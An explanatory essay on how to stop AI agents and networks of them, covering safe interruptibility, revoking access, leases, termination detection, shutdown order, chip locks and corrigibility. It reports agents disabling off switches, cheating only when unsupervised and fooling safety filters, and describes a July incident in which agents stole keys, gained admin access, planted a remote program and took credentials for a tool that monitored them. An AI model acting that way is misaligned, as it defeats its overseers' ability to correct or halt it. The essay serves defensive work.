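In a network, an agent that is never interrupted itself can learn to prevent interruptions of other agents. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Each car earns reward for arriving quickly and loses some for getting too close to the car in front. Adam, in the front car, often takes control and brakes, while Bob, in the car behind, never takes control. But Adam is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close, so Bob's car learns to tailgate, because the faster trip outweighs the small penalty. Adam then no longer dares to brake on an icy bend, although his brakes still work.

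Giving each car a learning method that is safe for a single agent would not prevent this. The original definition doesn't fit the case either, because the best policy for one car depends on the policy of the other, and groups of learning agents often never settle on optimal behaviour at all. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define dynamic safe interruptibility by what happens in a single step of learning. There are two conditions:

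1. Some schedule of *θ* rising to 1 still lets the agents try every combination of actions in every state infinitely often.
2. Given the agents' current tables, the state and the action, the probability of each possible new table is the same whatever the value of *θ*:

*P*(*Q*ₜ₊₁ | *Q*ₜ, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *θ*) = *P*(*Q*ₜ₊₁ | *Q*ₜ, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

Whether agents can meet the second condition depends on what they observe. A joint action learner sees what every agent did and keeps a value for each combination of actions. An independent learner keeps values only for its own actions and treats the other agents as part of the environment. If ten agents each have five possible actions, a joint action learner needs almost 10 million entries for each state, while an independent learner needs five. Large systems therefore tend to use independent learners.

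For joint action learners, sufficient exploration and a neutral learning rule are enough. A rule is neutral if its formula does not use *θ* and, given the state, the joint action and the tables, *θ* has no further influence on the experience the agent learns from. Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are neutral, but Sarsa isn't, because each of its experiences includes a next action that an interruption may have forced.

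Exploration gets harder as the group grows, because the proof counts only steps on which every agent explores and none obeys a stop. If three agents each explore 10% of the time and ignore 10% of stops, and the operator is always trying to stop them all, such a step occurs about once in a million. El Mhamdi and colleagues expect faster schedules to work in practice, since few operators would try to stop every agent all the time.

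Independent learners fail even in a very simple game. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if they match and nothing otherwise. Interruptions force agent A to play 0 and agent B to play 1. Suppose B currently prefers 1. It plays 0 only if it ignores the interruption, explores, and picks 0, which has probability (*ε*/2)(1 − *θ*). With *ε* at 0.2, A's choice of 0 is rewarded 10% of the time without interruptions but only 1% of the time when *θ* is 0.9. A sees only that 0 has become a much worse choice. A joint action learner would record separately that both agents earn 1 when both play 0 and nothing when A plays 0 and B plays 1, and interruptions cannot change either reward.

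### Removing interrupted steps

El Mhamdi and colleagues fix independent learning by giving every agent a signal after each step that indicates whether any agent in the group was interrupted. If one was, every agent discards that step from its learning. The remaining experience resembles that of a group that is never interrupted, and they prove that this restores dynamic safe interruptibility for neutral learning rules with enough exploration.

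The proof requires interruptions to depend only on the state and the actions, not on the step's outcome. Suppose an action leads to a delivery 80% of the time and to a ditch 20% of the time. If the operator labels the step "interrupted" whenever the robot lands in the ditch, pruning removes every fall from the data, and the robot learns that the action always works. Orseau and Armstrong had warned that deleting interrupted histories could bias learning in this way. This bias may be hard to avoid outside a simulator, because people often interrupt after they see something go wrong.

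Pruning also becomes wasteful in a large network. If operators independently interrupt each of 1,000 agents on 1% of steps, only about one step in 23,000 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) has no interruption anywhere. The signal must also cover every agent that can affect the others. OpenAI could not have supplied such a signal in July, because the leaders of its response did not know that its agents had formed a network.

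### Steering agents with the stop button

Adam could also brake on purpose to teach Bob's car to tailgate. An attacker who wants to change what an agent learns normally has to tamper with its rewards, data or weights, but here access to the stop button is enough. A competitor could drive the Sarsa delivery robot off the short route by stopping it there on just a quarter of its trips, and each stop could look like reasonable caution.

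El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that the same defence works against careless and malicious operators. If each learning step is independent of *θ*, the operator's motives don't affect it. They acknowledge a gap in their guarantee, however. Interruptions can still cause agents to update some entries more often than others, and where a group could settle into several stable patterns, this may decide which one it reaches. In the matching game, an operator who kept forcing both agents to play 1 might get them to settle on 1 instead of 0. The choice doesn't matter in that game, but in a market the operator might profit from one pattern and lose from another.

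*Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Åslund, El Mhamdi et al., 2018) identifies a further drawback of adding an adversary. The more likely the agent is to follow the optimal policy in the limit, the less likely it is to escape a dangerous situation the adversary has created, so designers have to trade one against the other.

If an agent learns from its pauses, everyone who can press its stop button is also, in a small way, training it. This is a reason to restrict and log the use of stop buttons more strictly during training than in deployment. When the agent's weights are fixed, it is reasonable to let many people order a short pause.

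### Agents that foresee an interruption

Q-learning does not predict what will happen after an action, so it cannot plan around a stop. Orseau and Armstrong prove that even an idealised planner can be safely interruptible, though only in the weak sense. Their agent searches a list of every computable, deterministic environment for the first that is consistent with its history, then follows the best plan for that environment, with occasional bursts of random exploration. No real computer could run this agent, but the proof shows that planning and great intelligence do not by themselves make an agent resist interruption.

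But this planner evaluates each plan as if nothing will stop it from carrying the plan out. A planner that included the operator's stops in its predictions would give the delivery robot's short route the same value as Sarsa does, 3.5, and would block the signal. *Discovering Agents* (2022) makes the general point that when a human can override an agent's decisions, the agent will usually get less reward if it ignores what it knows about how the override works. Safe interruptibility therefore requires an agent to forgo reward. Whether an agent that reasons about its own shutdown can meet that requirement depends on its goals as well as its learning rule.

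*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the theory to every case in which the executed action differs from the chosen one, including damage and safety filters. Langlois and Everitt show that whether a method ignores interruptions depends on the objective it satisfies in the long run. Researchers had suspected that it depended on whether the method was off-policy, like Q-learning, which can learn about one policy while following another, or on-policy, like Sarsa. But Virtual Sarsa, which draws its next action from the agent's own policy as Safe Sarsa does, is on-policy and still ignores interruptions.

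In the main experiment, an agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real. Doing the task as intended gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward gives 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before any real attempt, a supervisor runs the agent's policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real run, which carries a penalty of 3. For each method, the learned behaviour was the same in all 100 training runs.

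| Method | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Reward for its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Cheats | Tries to cheat, and the supervisor aborts | −3 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Cheats | Would try to cheat | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Behaves honestly | Cheats | 3 |

Evolution strategies try variations of a whole policy and favour those with the highest total reward. They found the most dangerous solution, which is to behave well only when the supervisor is checking. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low scores, because these algorithms make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

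An agent that learns to ignore interruptions can also fail to avoid other things that disrupt its actions. In another test, an agent could drink whisky on its way to a goal for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did not disable the off switch but drank the whisky, while ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. A designer can train an agent to avoid the whisky and leave the switch alone by recording an operator's stop as a changed action and drunkenness as an effect of the environment, provided the two are easy to tell apart.

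An agent that acts as though nobody will stop it also has no reason to prepare for an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of an agent that someone interrupts at 2 a.m. every night. The operator would want it to accept the interruption and also to wrap up its work beforehand, just as the file-moving agent should finish the copy it has started. Orseau and Armstrong think this may need a completely different solution.

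### Language models and policy gradients

Most reinforcement learning of language models uses policy-gradient methods, which make actions more likely when better-than-expected reward follows and keep no table of optimal values. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether such methods could easily be made safely interruptible, and El Mhamdi and colleagues left neural networks to later work. In the early grid test by Leike and colleagues, the policy-gradient method A2C learned to press the button that disabled the stop.

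Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* that when a supervisor overrides some of an agent's actions, those steps drop out of the policy gradient and the agent learns only from the others. Interruptions still affect what the agent learns about its earlier choices, so dropping the overridden steps does not prune them completely. If the delivery robot used a policy gradient, it would learn nothing directly from being forced to park. But its decision to take the short route would still count as one of its own steps, followed by an average reward of 3.5, so the robot would learn to go another way.

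Length limits provide some evidence about language models. During training, the software cuts off any response that grows too long, and developers must choose whether to penalise or discard the cut-off attempts, as they would if a person had interrupted the model. The comparison is imperfect because the response's length triggers the cut-off, not a person's decision. *DAPO* (2025), a training system for language models, penalises cut-off attempts by default and tests discarding them as an alternative. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), penalties taught the model to avoid the cut-off by using fewer words, as its developers wanted, without harming later training.

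Discarding the responses can have the opposite effect. *VL Norm* (2025) reports that discarding produced the longest responses of the methods compared, probably because overlong responses no longer carried a penalty. In an experiment in *EasyPPO* (2026), the share of responses that hit the limit approached 100%, while reward among the few completed ones rose. This happens because training then maximises the average reward of completed responses, regardless of how many are completed. Suppose one policy finishes 90% of its answers and gets 60% of those right, while another finishes 10% and gets 90% of those right. Discarding favours the second policy, even though it is right only 9% of the time overall, compared with 54% for the first. Discarding can also leave too little data to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which it removed most of each batch and learning stalled.

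If the comparison holds, developers who train agents on long tasks have no easy option. Penalising every run that an operator stops teaches the agent to avoid being stopped, which it might do by behaving well or by hiding what it does. Discarding those runs removes the evidence that anything was wrong with them. *Enter the Matrix* proposes a middle option, in which the interrupted agent continues in a simulation and so sees no loss of reward. An agent working on the open internet would need a convincing simulation of everything it was connected to.

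The problem is less severe for agents already in use, because their weights usually stay fixed while they work. Stopping one teaches it nothing unless the developer later trains it on the record. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to build shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, where it cannot tamper with them. This protects the control, but an agent can adapt to interruptions without tampering with it, as Bob's car did when Adam braked.

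### When developers want agents to avoid being stopped

Some robotics researchers deliberately train agents to avoid interventions. They reason that a supervisor steps in when the robot does something bad, so a robot that is never stopped must be behaving well. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) sets the penalty for interventions so that, under certain conditions, no optimal policy triggers one.

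*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows when this fails. If the supervisor intervenes whenever the robot departs from what an expert would do, the robot can avoid interventions only by doing the task properly. Most supervisors intervene less often. In one simulation, an emergency stop prevented a lunar lander from descending too fast near the ground, and the lander avoided the stop by never landing. A version that also had to stay close to an earlier, partly competent policy learned to land. Langlois and Everitt describe a worse outcome in an earlier experiment, where an agent learned to fool the filter meant to block its dangerous actions.

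Safe interruptibility avoids these failures by preventing the agent from learning from interruptions, but Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is already correct. If the function rewards dangerous behaviour, a safely interruptible agent will accept every stop and resume the behaviour each time. OpenAI's agents had earned reward in training for getting answers by unintended means. Had they been safely interruptible, they would have had no reason to resist a halt or to behave differently after it.

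## Stopping every part of a network

Even an agent that accepts every order to stop can leave work running elsewhere. The sub-agent, the midnight job and the administrator's password in the shared notes would all remain if the company moving its files shut down only its main agent.

OpenAI had this problem on July 19. Agents regained administrator access to its software store with key material that earlier agents had left there. The new agents ran on a different model and, according to OpenAI, could generate administrator credentials whenever they needed them. Shutting down all the earlier agents would not have prevented this.

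A complete stop leaves no running descendant, no usable permission and no pending action. Descendants are the agent's sub-agents, their sub-agents, and any ordinary programs these have started. A usable permission is a password, key or account that the agent obtained, copied or passed on and that still works. A pending action is one that will happen unless somebody prevents it, such as a scheduled job or a payment a bank has accepted but not yet made. A complete stop does not undo what the agent has already done.

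### Why a confirmation is not enough

Operators tend to rely on a few signs that a stop has worked. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) explain what each sign does not establish.

| What the operator sees | What it establishes | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A service acknowledges the cancellation | The service received the request and may have acted on it | The underlying work and its sub-agents carry on |
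| The program exits | One program has ended | Remote tasks, timers and queued jobs run |
| A service rejects the agent's token (a digital pass) | That token no longer works there | Other credentials made from it still work, and accepted requests go through |
| One service has no open work | That service is clear for now | A message arrives from another service |

A stop can pass the first three checks and still fail. In one example, an agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside service. The operator cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the program exit. A worker on another machine then picks up the message and completes the reservation.

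Some of these failures are built into common software. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used agent frameworks. Five of them can ask a person to approve an action, but in all five the request paused only the branch that made it. If an agent asked permission to send an email while deleting a file in parallel, the deletion went ahead before the person had answered. When Khan ran the frameworks with real models, other actions took effect while a request was pending in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more realistic customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the flaw did not appear, though malicious instructions could trigger it.

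Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that every action must pass through. Once an operator cancels a run, the gate blocks any further actions from it. The gate prevented every failure Khan had measured and added about a millisecond to each write. It can stop only actions that go through it, and programs on the same machine may still affect one another through shared files or memory.

### Recording who started whom

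An operator can't stop descendants it doesn't know about. The program that launches agents should record each new agent's parent, credentials and location, and any jobs it schedules. It should create the record before the launch, so that a crash between the two steps can't leave an unrecorded agent running. Agents should not be able to edit the record.

Following these records down from a dangerous agent works if every agent has one parent, but agents often share helpers. Suppose the file agent and a payroll agent both send work to a document reader. Stopping everything below the file agent would also stop the reader, which would disrupt payroll. Limiting the stop to the company's own agents would miss sub-agents that another firm runs.

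*VERA* (2026), a design for revoking permissions between agents, uses a signed graph of who delegated to whom. If *G* is the graph and *e* is the delegation to be removed, the agents that lose their authority are

reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*}).

This means the agents that authorised sources can reach through the graph now but could not reach without *e*. The document reader keeps its authority because the payroll agent's delegation is still valid. For such cases, Zhu and Wang add a safeguard that requires the reader to switch a piece of work to the payroll agent's permission before continuing it. This stops the reader from passing off the file agent's authority as the payroll agent's.

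That precision suits a mistaken permission better than a dangerous instruction. If the reader has taken in a plan from the file agent, a valid permission from payroll doesn't make the reader safe, so the company should pause it while someone checks.

Launch records would also have been little help in finding the network that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI's evaluation system had started the agents separately and they recruited one another through the message board. An operator in that position needs records of the agents' communication as well, or has to stop the whole evaluation.

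### Blocking launches before stopping agents

Stopping agents one by one can fail even when responders work quickly. Suppose 100 agents are running, each starts new ones at a rate of 0.1 a minute, and responders stop 5% of the running agents each minute. If *N*₀ is the starting number, *b* the launch rate and *d* the stopping rate, the number running after *t* minutes is

*N* = *N*₀ exp((*b* − *d*)*t*),

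where exp(*x*) is the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. After half an hour there are 100 × exp(1.5), or about 450. By then the responders have stopped about 350 agents, yet they face more than four times as many as at the start. If they block launches first, *b* is zero and 100 × exp(−1.5), or about 22, remain.

| What responders do, while stopping 5% a minute | Agents running after 30 minutes |
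|---|---|
| Leave launches open | about 450 |
| Block launches after 10 minutes | about 61 |
| Block at once, but miss one launch in ten | about 30 |
| Block every launch at once | about 22 |

The number of running agents falls only if agents stop faster than new ones start. If a block on launches missed half of them, agents would start as fast as they stopped, and the number would stay at 100. Even with a perfect block, stopping 5% of the remaining agents each minute would take about an hour and a half to get from 100 agents down to one, so responders would still need a faster way to stop the rest.

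Responders have to block everything that can start an agent, including schedulers and queues. Many cloud systems automatically restart a program that stops, so responders need to switch that feature off before they kill any programs.

A standing limit on the number of agents also helps, because it slows growth before anyone raises an alarm. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes how two agents that share a purchase limit may check it at the same moment and both buy the last permitted item. Its solution is to check and reserve the quantity in one indivisible step. A launcher could reserve places for new agents in the same way.

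### Permissions, connections and computing power

Once launches have stopped, the operator can revoke the agents' credentials. It also has to revoke any credentials the agents created from their own, or those will keep working. Revocation does not cancel requests that an agent has already submitted. If the file agent has asked the storage company to publish a folder, revoking the agent's password prevents a second attempt. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that this does not establish whether the first attempt succeeded. Staff have to ask the storage company, and cancel the request if there is still time.

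Cutting network access works even on agents and credentials that nobody has identified, but it isolates only the systems on the operator's side. On July 11, OpenAI's agents installed a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. Cutting OpenAI's connections would have stopped its agents from sending more commands, but the program would have kept running until Hugging Face removed it.

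A network is much easier to cut off if its designers have limited its connections from the start. Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping markets of agents apart from the open internet and letting the agents reach outside data only through vetted gateways. The operator then has only a few connections to close.

Cutting off computing power is the surest way to end a program, since even an agent that nobody has recorded needs a processor to run. But this also ends everyone else's work on the same machines and erases their memory, including any evidence in it. The agent's code may also run again when the machines restart. In July, agents replaced a trusted software image in OpenAI's store with one of their own. A machine that started from that image would have run the agents' code, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did. Responders can avoid this risk by rebuilding machines from software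 copies the agents could not have changed.

All these steps require the operator to reach something and switch it off. A lease, by contrast, is a permission that expires unless somebody renews it. Computer scientists have used leases since the 1980s to keep copies of files consistent when machines lose contact. If the file agent's access lasts five minutes at a time, the company can stop the agent by not renewing the lease. The access then ends within five minutes, plus any difference between the machines' clocks, even if the company can't find the agent. The lease on any permission the agent passes to a sub-agent must end no later than the agent's own lease. The service that grants access should use its own clock, because an agent may be able to change the clock on its machine.

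Shorter leases stop an agent sooner but make a fault in the renewal system more disruptive. A five-minute lease would suit the file agent, while a hospital's scheduling agent might need an hour or a backup. On July 9, agents obtained access tokens for OpenAI's store that were valid for a year, which is so long that expiry is little use for stopping an agent. Agents later stole the key that the store used to sign administrator tokens, so they could make their own. Expiry dates don't protect against a stolen signing key, so the operator has to replace the key, which invalidates every token that depends on it.

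### Knowing that the work has ended

Long before AI agents existed, computer scientists studied how to tell when a calculation spread across many machines has finished. Asking each machine in turn isn't reliable. Suppose agent B reports that it is idle. Agent A then sends B a task, finishes its own work and reports that it is idle too. Both reports were true when the agents made them, but B is now working.

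Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport's 1985 snapshot algorithm can record a task while it is in transit between participants. One participant records its own state and sends a message called a marker along each of its outgoing connections. When any other participant receives its first marker, it records its state and sends out markers before any other messages. Each participant also records the messages that arrive on its other incoming connections, stopping on each one when a marker arrives there.

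In the example, B starts the snapshot while idle and sends A a marker. By the time the marker arrives, A has sent the task and become idle. A records that it is idle and sends a marker back. Messages on a connection arrive in order, so the task reaches B before the marker does, and B records the task as in transit. The snapshot contains two idle agents and an unfinished task. If it had contained no task, the work would have been over, because nothing could have restarted either agent.

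Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten's 1980 method tracks work as it spreads. Every message that hands over work must eventually get a receipt, and each agent counts the receipts it is still owed. An agent that was idle when work arrived holds back the receipt for that work until it is idle again and has received every receipt it is owed. If more work arrives in the meantime, it sends those receipts immediately.

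Suppose the file agent gives work to B and C, and B passes part of its share to D. The file agent is owed two receipts and B is owed one. C finishes and sends its receipt. B finishes its own part but has to wait for D. When D finishes, it sends a receipt to B, which then sends one to the file agent. Once the file agent is idle and owed nothing, all the work has ended.

Neither method stops anything, and both assume that the participants follow the rules.

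| Assumption | How an agent can break it | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Participants report honestly | It sends a receipt and keeps working | The harness keeps the count, out of the agent's reach |
| Messages use known connections | It leaves notes in shared storage | Operators close the storage during the stop |
| An idle participant stays idle until a message arrives | It sets a timer | Operators count every timer as unfinished work |
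| Everyone taking part is known | It starts a program on another company's server | Operators block outside connections and search past logs |

A crash is less dangerous than a false report that work has stopped. If D crashes, the operator never gets its receipt and keeps waiting for work that may have ended. But if D sends the receipt and keeps working, the operator wrongly believes the work has stopped. Both methods would have failed with the July message board, because no marker or receipt would have passed through it.

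Zhu and Wang check the services where actions take effect instead of relying on the agents. First, the operator retires the agents' authority and fixes a list of the messages already sent under it. Each service then sets up a fence, which is a rule that rejects any later request under the retired authority. The service also accounts for everything it accepted earlier. Every message on the list must be recorded as exactly one of accepted, rejected or expired. An agent may go on computing after this, but it can't use the old authority to act.

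The system gives one of three verdicts: the authority has no remaining effect, it still has some, or the evidence is insufficient. The passage of time alone never changes a verdict of insufficient evidence to one of no remaining effect. In a small test without real outside services, a previously scheduled action still went through in two runs that relied on cancellation and in one that retired the authority but set up no fence. A fence blocked the action in both runs that used one.

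The guarantee depends on a complete list of services and on agents being unable to reach any others. In July, OpenAI's agents found routes that the company hadn't known about, so a list made beforehand would have been incomplete. The third verdict is still useful because it lets responders report that they don't know.

### Stopping in a safe order

Blocking launches first is usually safe, but the best order for the other steps depends on what the agents are doing. For comparison, a reactor in a chemical plant may hold material under great heat and pressure, and Perez explains that stopping it abruptly can cause the explosion or leak that operators want to avoid. Engineers therefore set the shutdown sequence in advance. When a measurement crosses a limit, automatic controls close valves and bring the plant to a defined safe state. Relief valves and physical barriers provide protection if the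 controls fail. In a common design, the plant also moves towards the safe state if it loses power or the control signal.

For the file agent, staff could block new launches, hold new tool calls, let the current copy finish, and cancel the midnight job before revoking access and ending the programs. If they revoked access first, the copy would fail halfway, and they might be unable to cancel the job because only the agent's account could do so. If the agent were stealing data, they would revoke its access first.

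The controls that perform a shutdown need protection too. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware that could reprogram the safety controllers. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

Stopping one train can endanger the train behind it. Under the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, the guard of a stalled train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, placing small explosive charges on the rails to warn the driver of the next train. A driver who set one off had to stop, and had to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

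Agents that depend on a halted agent are like a train running behind one that has stopped. If they take the halted agent's silence for a fault, they may repeat their requests or start a replacement. An operator should therefore notify the programs that manage those agents, and those programs should treat the silence as a reason to wait. On modern trains, a passenger alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver, who can continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely. Similarly, an agent might finish the current file before stopping.

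A safe state also has to last. In July 2013, a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked overnight on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. The engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people.

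An agent's isolation can depend on something easy to overlook, such as a firewall rule that another team removes the next morning. Whoever declares a system safe should list the measures that keep it safe and who could undo them.

Many alarms don't call for a full shutdown. An operator can first slow an agent down, then hold its riskier tool calls, pause it, isolate it, revoke its access and finally terminate it. Even slowing agents down can change the outcome. In the race between launches and stops, limiting each agent to 0.04 launches a minute would make the number of running agents fall.

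Escalating the response one step at a time is a mistake when agents are gaining control quickly. On July 19, OpenAI's agents went from reading stored secrets to full control of a machine in 76 minutes. Operators should decide beforehand what evidence justifies skipping the milder steps. One clear example is an agent holding credentials for the monitoring or shutdown system.

### OpenAI's shutdown, July 20 to 29

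On the evening of July 19 (UTC), OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs and disabling the evaluation. The rest of the shutdown took ten days.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| First hours of July 20 | Ended six groups of containers that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts made by agents |
| From July 20 | Blocked ExploitGym from running, cut outbound network access for research sandboxes, and later removed the software store from that environment |
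| By July 23 | Reported all work involving the research model's family shut down, and locked the weights |
| July 25 | Stopped all training and use of the model that led the attack, and of models derived from it |
| July 29 | Shut down another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family |

These measures covered all three parts of a complete stop. OpenAI ended programs, removed accounts and closed the message repositories. It also rebuilt the affected cluster of machines, its database and its storage, which should have removed anything agents had left there to run later. Cutting the network for every sandbox was a blunt step, but by then the company had good reason to think it didn't know all the routes out.

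OpenAI does not explain what remained to stop on July 25 if all work involving the family had ended by July 23. The earlier report was incomplete, because a checkpoint was still running until it was shut down on July 29. OpenAI describes this checkpoint as "low-traffic", which may be why nobody noticed it, since a search for busy systems can miss a model that few people use. A record of every checkpoint and where it was loaded would have been a better guide. By Zhu and Wang's standard, the correct verdict on July 23 was that the evidence was insufficient.

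It is also unclear whether OpenAI replaced all the secrets that agents read on July 19, because its account of the response doesn't mention it. Even if a company shuts down every agent, someone could still use a stolen password until the company replaces it.

### One company's switch, and locks in chips

OpenAI was unusually well placed to stop its agents because it controlled the weights, the evaluation and the research environment, but it still depended on the other companies whose systems the agents had used. A business that rents its model and servers would have much less control. It might shut down an agent but leave copies of the agent's credentials working at several other companies.

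Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain a working way to stop an agent system at each site where someone can halt part of it, along with emergency power for public authorities over the infrastructure. Several switches also protect against the failure of any one. But the companies would need shared identifiers for agents and tasks, or each would search for the same one under a different name. They would also have to exchange confirmations, because two services can both report no open work while a message is still on its way between them.

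Perez also cites proposals to build the stop into AI chips. In one version, a chip works only while it holds a valid licence from an outside authority. If the authority doesn't renew the licence, the chip stops, whatever program it is running and whoever owns the building. This could help against an agent that has taken over a data centre's software, or against stolen weights running on chips that require such a licence.

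Chip locks have considerable drawbacks. A basic lock would stop a hospital's agents along with dangerous ones. Agents could move to chips already in use that have no lock, and someone with physical access to a chip might disable its lock. Whoever held the licensing keys could switch off a large part of the economy, and the theft of OpenAI's signing key suggests that attackers would want them. Short licences would stop a dangerous system sooner but make an outage at the licensing authority more damaging.

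Chip locks therefore look more promising as a last resort for large data centres than as the usual way to stop an agent. They would also not stop pending actions that run on ordinary processors, such as the file company's midnight job.

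## Whether an AI can be designed to halt itself

Outside controls would be needed less if agents cooperated when told to stop, and less still if a dangerous agent stopped itself. Researchers have been trying to specify such an agent since at least 2010. Most start from the argument that a capable agent will tend to resist being stopped unless someone designs it not to.

### Why an agent might avoid shutdown

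The computer scientist Stuart Russell put the argument in one line about a robot sent for coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". It needs no survival instinct, only four premises:

1. The agent has goals and picks whichever action serves them best.
2. For almost any goal, it will achieve more by staying on.
3. It knows that people can switch it off, and it can interfere.
4. Nothing else it cares about outweighs the advantage of staying on.

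The first premise may not fit language models, which were not built to maximise a single goal. Conitzer points out in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* that the goal in a prompt is only one influence on a model's output. This makes the agent harder to predict, but not necessarily safer. If training has made an agent persistent, it could keep working after a stop command even without any plan to survive.

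Krakovna and Kramar defend a version of the second premise in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They assume that training determines how an agent behaves in situations it has met but not what it values elsewhere, and that every reward function consistent with its training is equally likely. In a new situation, the agent can either shut down or move to a state it can keep returning to. If a reward function makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the rewards of those two states makes shutdown a mistake, provided the agent cares enough about later rewards. If there are nine such states, each function that favours shutdown has nine counterparts that don't, so the chance that the agent prefers shutdown is at most one in ten.

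The weak point is the assumption that all these functions are equally likely. Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one, even if its training never mentioned albino snakes. Similarly, an agent that has honoured many requests to stop will probably honour the next.

The third premise is false for some systems. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program that doesn't know it has an off switch and couldn't reach it. The premise is harder to deny for agents that can use a computer. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for a tool that was monitoring them.

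Thorstad (2026) argues against the fourth premise in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* by distinguishing what would be useful for an agent's goals from what the agent would actually pursue. Money is useful for nearly everyone's goals, yet most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. An agent that cares about human welfare might accept shutdown for similar reasons.

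Thorstad's objection is a good one against its main target, predictions that AI will resist shutdown even if doing so causes a catastrophe. It is weaker against predictions of everyday resistance. An agent with decent values might see no harm in finishing one more file before stopping. And a company that needs to be sure its agent will stop can't rely on the agent probably having no motive to resist.

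### Corrigibility and utility indifference

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out what a cooperative agent would have to do. It must:

- tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to change it or turn it off;
- not manipulate or deceive its programmers;
- tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least report the fault;
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates other agents.

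They then consider the narrower problem of designing an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, but it should not prevent or cause the press. Any sub-agents it builds should also obey the button. Until someone presses it, the agent should carry on with its work.

Soares and colleagues reject penalising the agent for tampering, because it would still want what tampering brings and so would have reason to look for methods that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. They would rather build an agent that never starts looking for such methods.

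Another obvious approach is to reward the agent for shutting down when told, but the reward is hard to set. Suppose the file-moving agent gets a reward of 10 for finishing a job, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button before it finishes. The agent can make sure that nobody presses the button or make sure that somebody does, and either action reduces its total reward by 1.

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Prevent the press | Cause the press |
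|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | **7** | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | **10** | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | **15** | 9 | 19 |

The agent leaves the button alone only if the reward is between 8 and 12. That range narrows as tampering gets easier. It also shifts whenever the agent's prospects change, so a reward inside the range could later fall outside it.

Utility indifference adjusts the reward automatically. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, introduced the idea with a person who sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. An ordinary AI would have reason to take control of the detonator or the person, so Armstrong asks what would happen if the AI were indifferent to the explosion. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, an agent that has taken action *a* and then sees the button pressed receives its shutdown score plus a correction:

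*f*(*a*) = E[normal score | no press, *a*] − E[shutdown score | press, *a*].

Here E means the average the agent expects. The correction makes both outcomes worth the same to the agent in advance. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will shut down when someone presses the button, and that it won't give up anything merely to make a press more or less likely.

The same correction removes any reason for an AI to keep its sub-agents stoppable. Suppose that fitting them with a stop control delays the job slightly and lowers its value from 10 to 9.9. The AI would leave the control out, even though this would be disastrous in a shutdown because the sub-agents would carry on.

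| | Sub-agents with a stop control | Sub-agents without one |
|---|---|---|
| Normal score, if nobody presses the button | 9.9 | 10 |
| Shutdown score, if somebody does | 5 | −100 |
| Correction | 4.9 | 110 |
| Total after a press | 9.9 | 10 |

The agent leaves the control out to save 0.1, because the correction fully compensates it for the shutdown, however bad that would be. In a network this is close to a fatal flaw, since stopping the parent would leave its descendants working.

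Indifference can also give an agent a reason to press its own button. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected score is 5 if it just watches the toss. But it could also build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected normal score without a press would be 10, and the correction would give the agent that same score after tails. The agent therefore builds the arm. A file agent built this way might arrange to be shut down whenever a job went badly.

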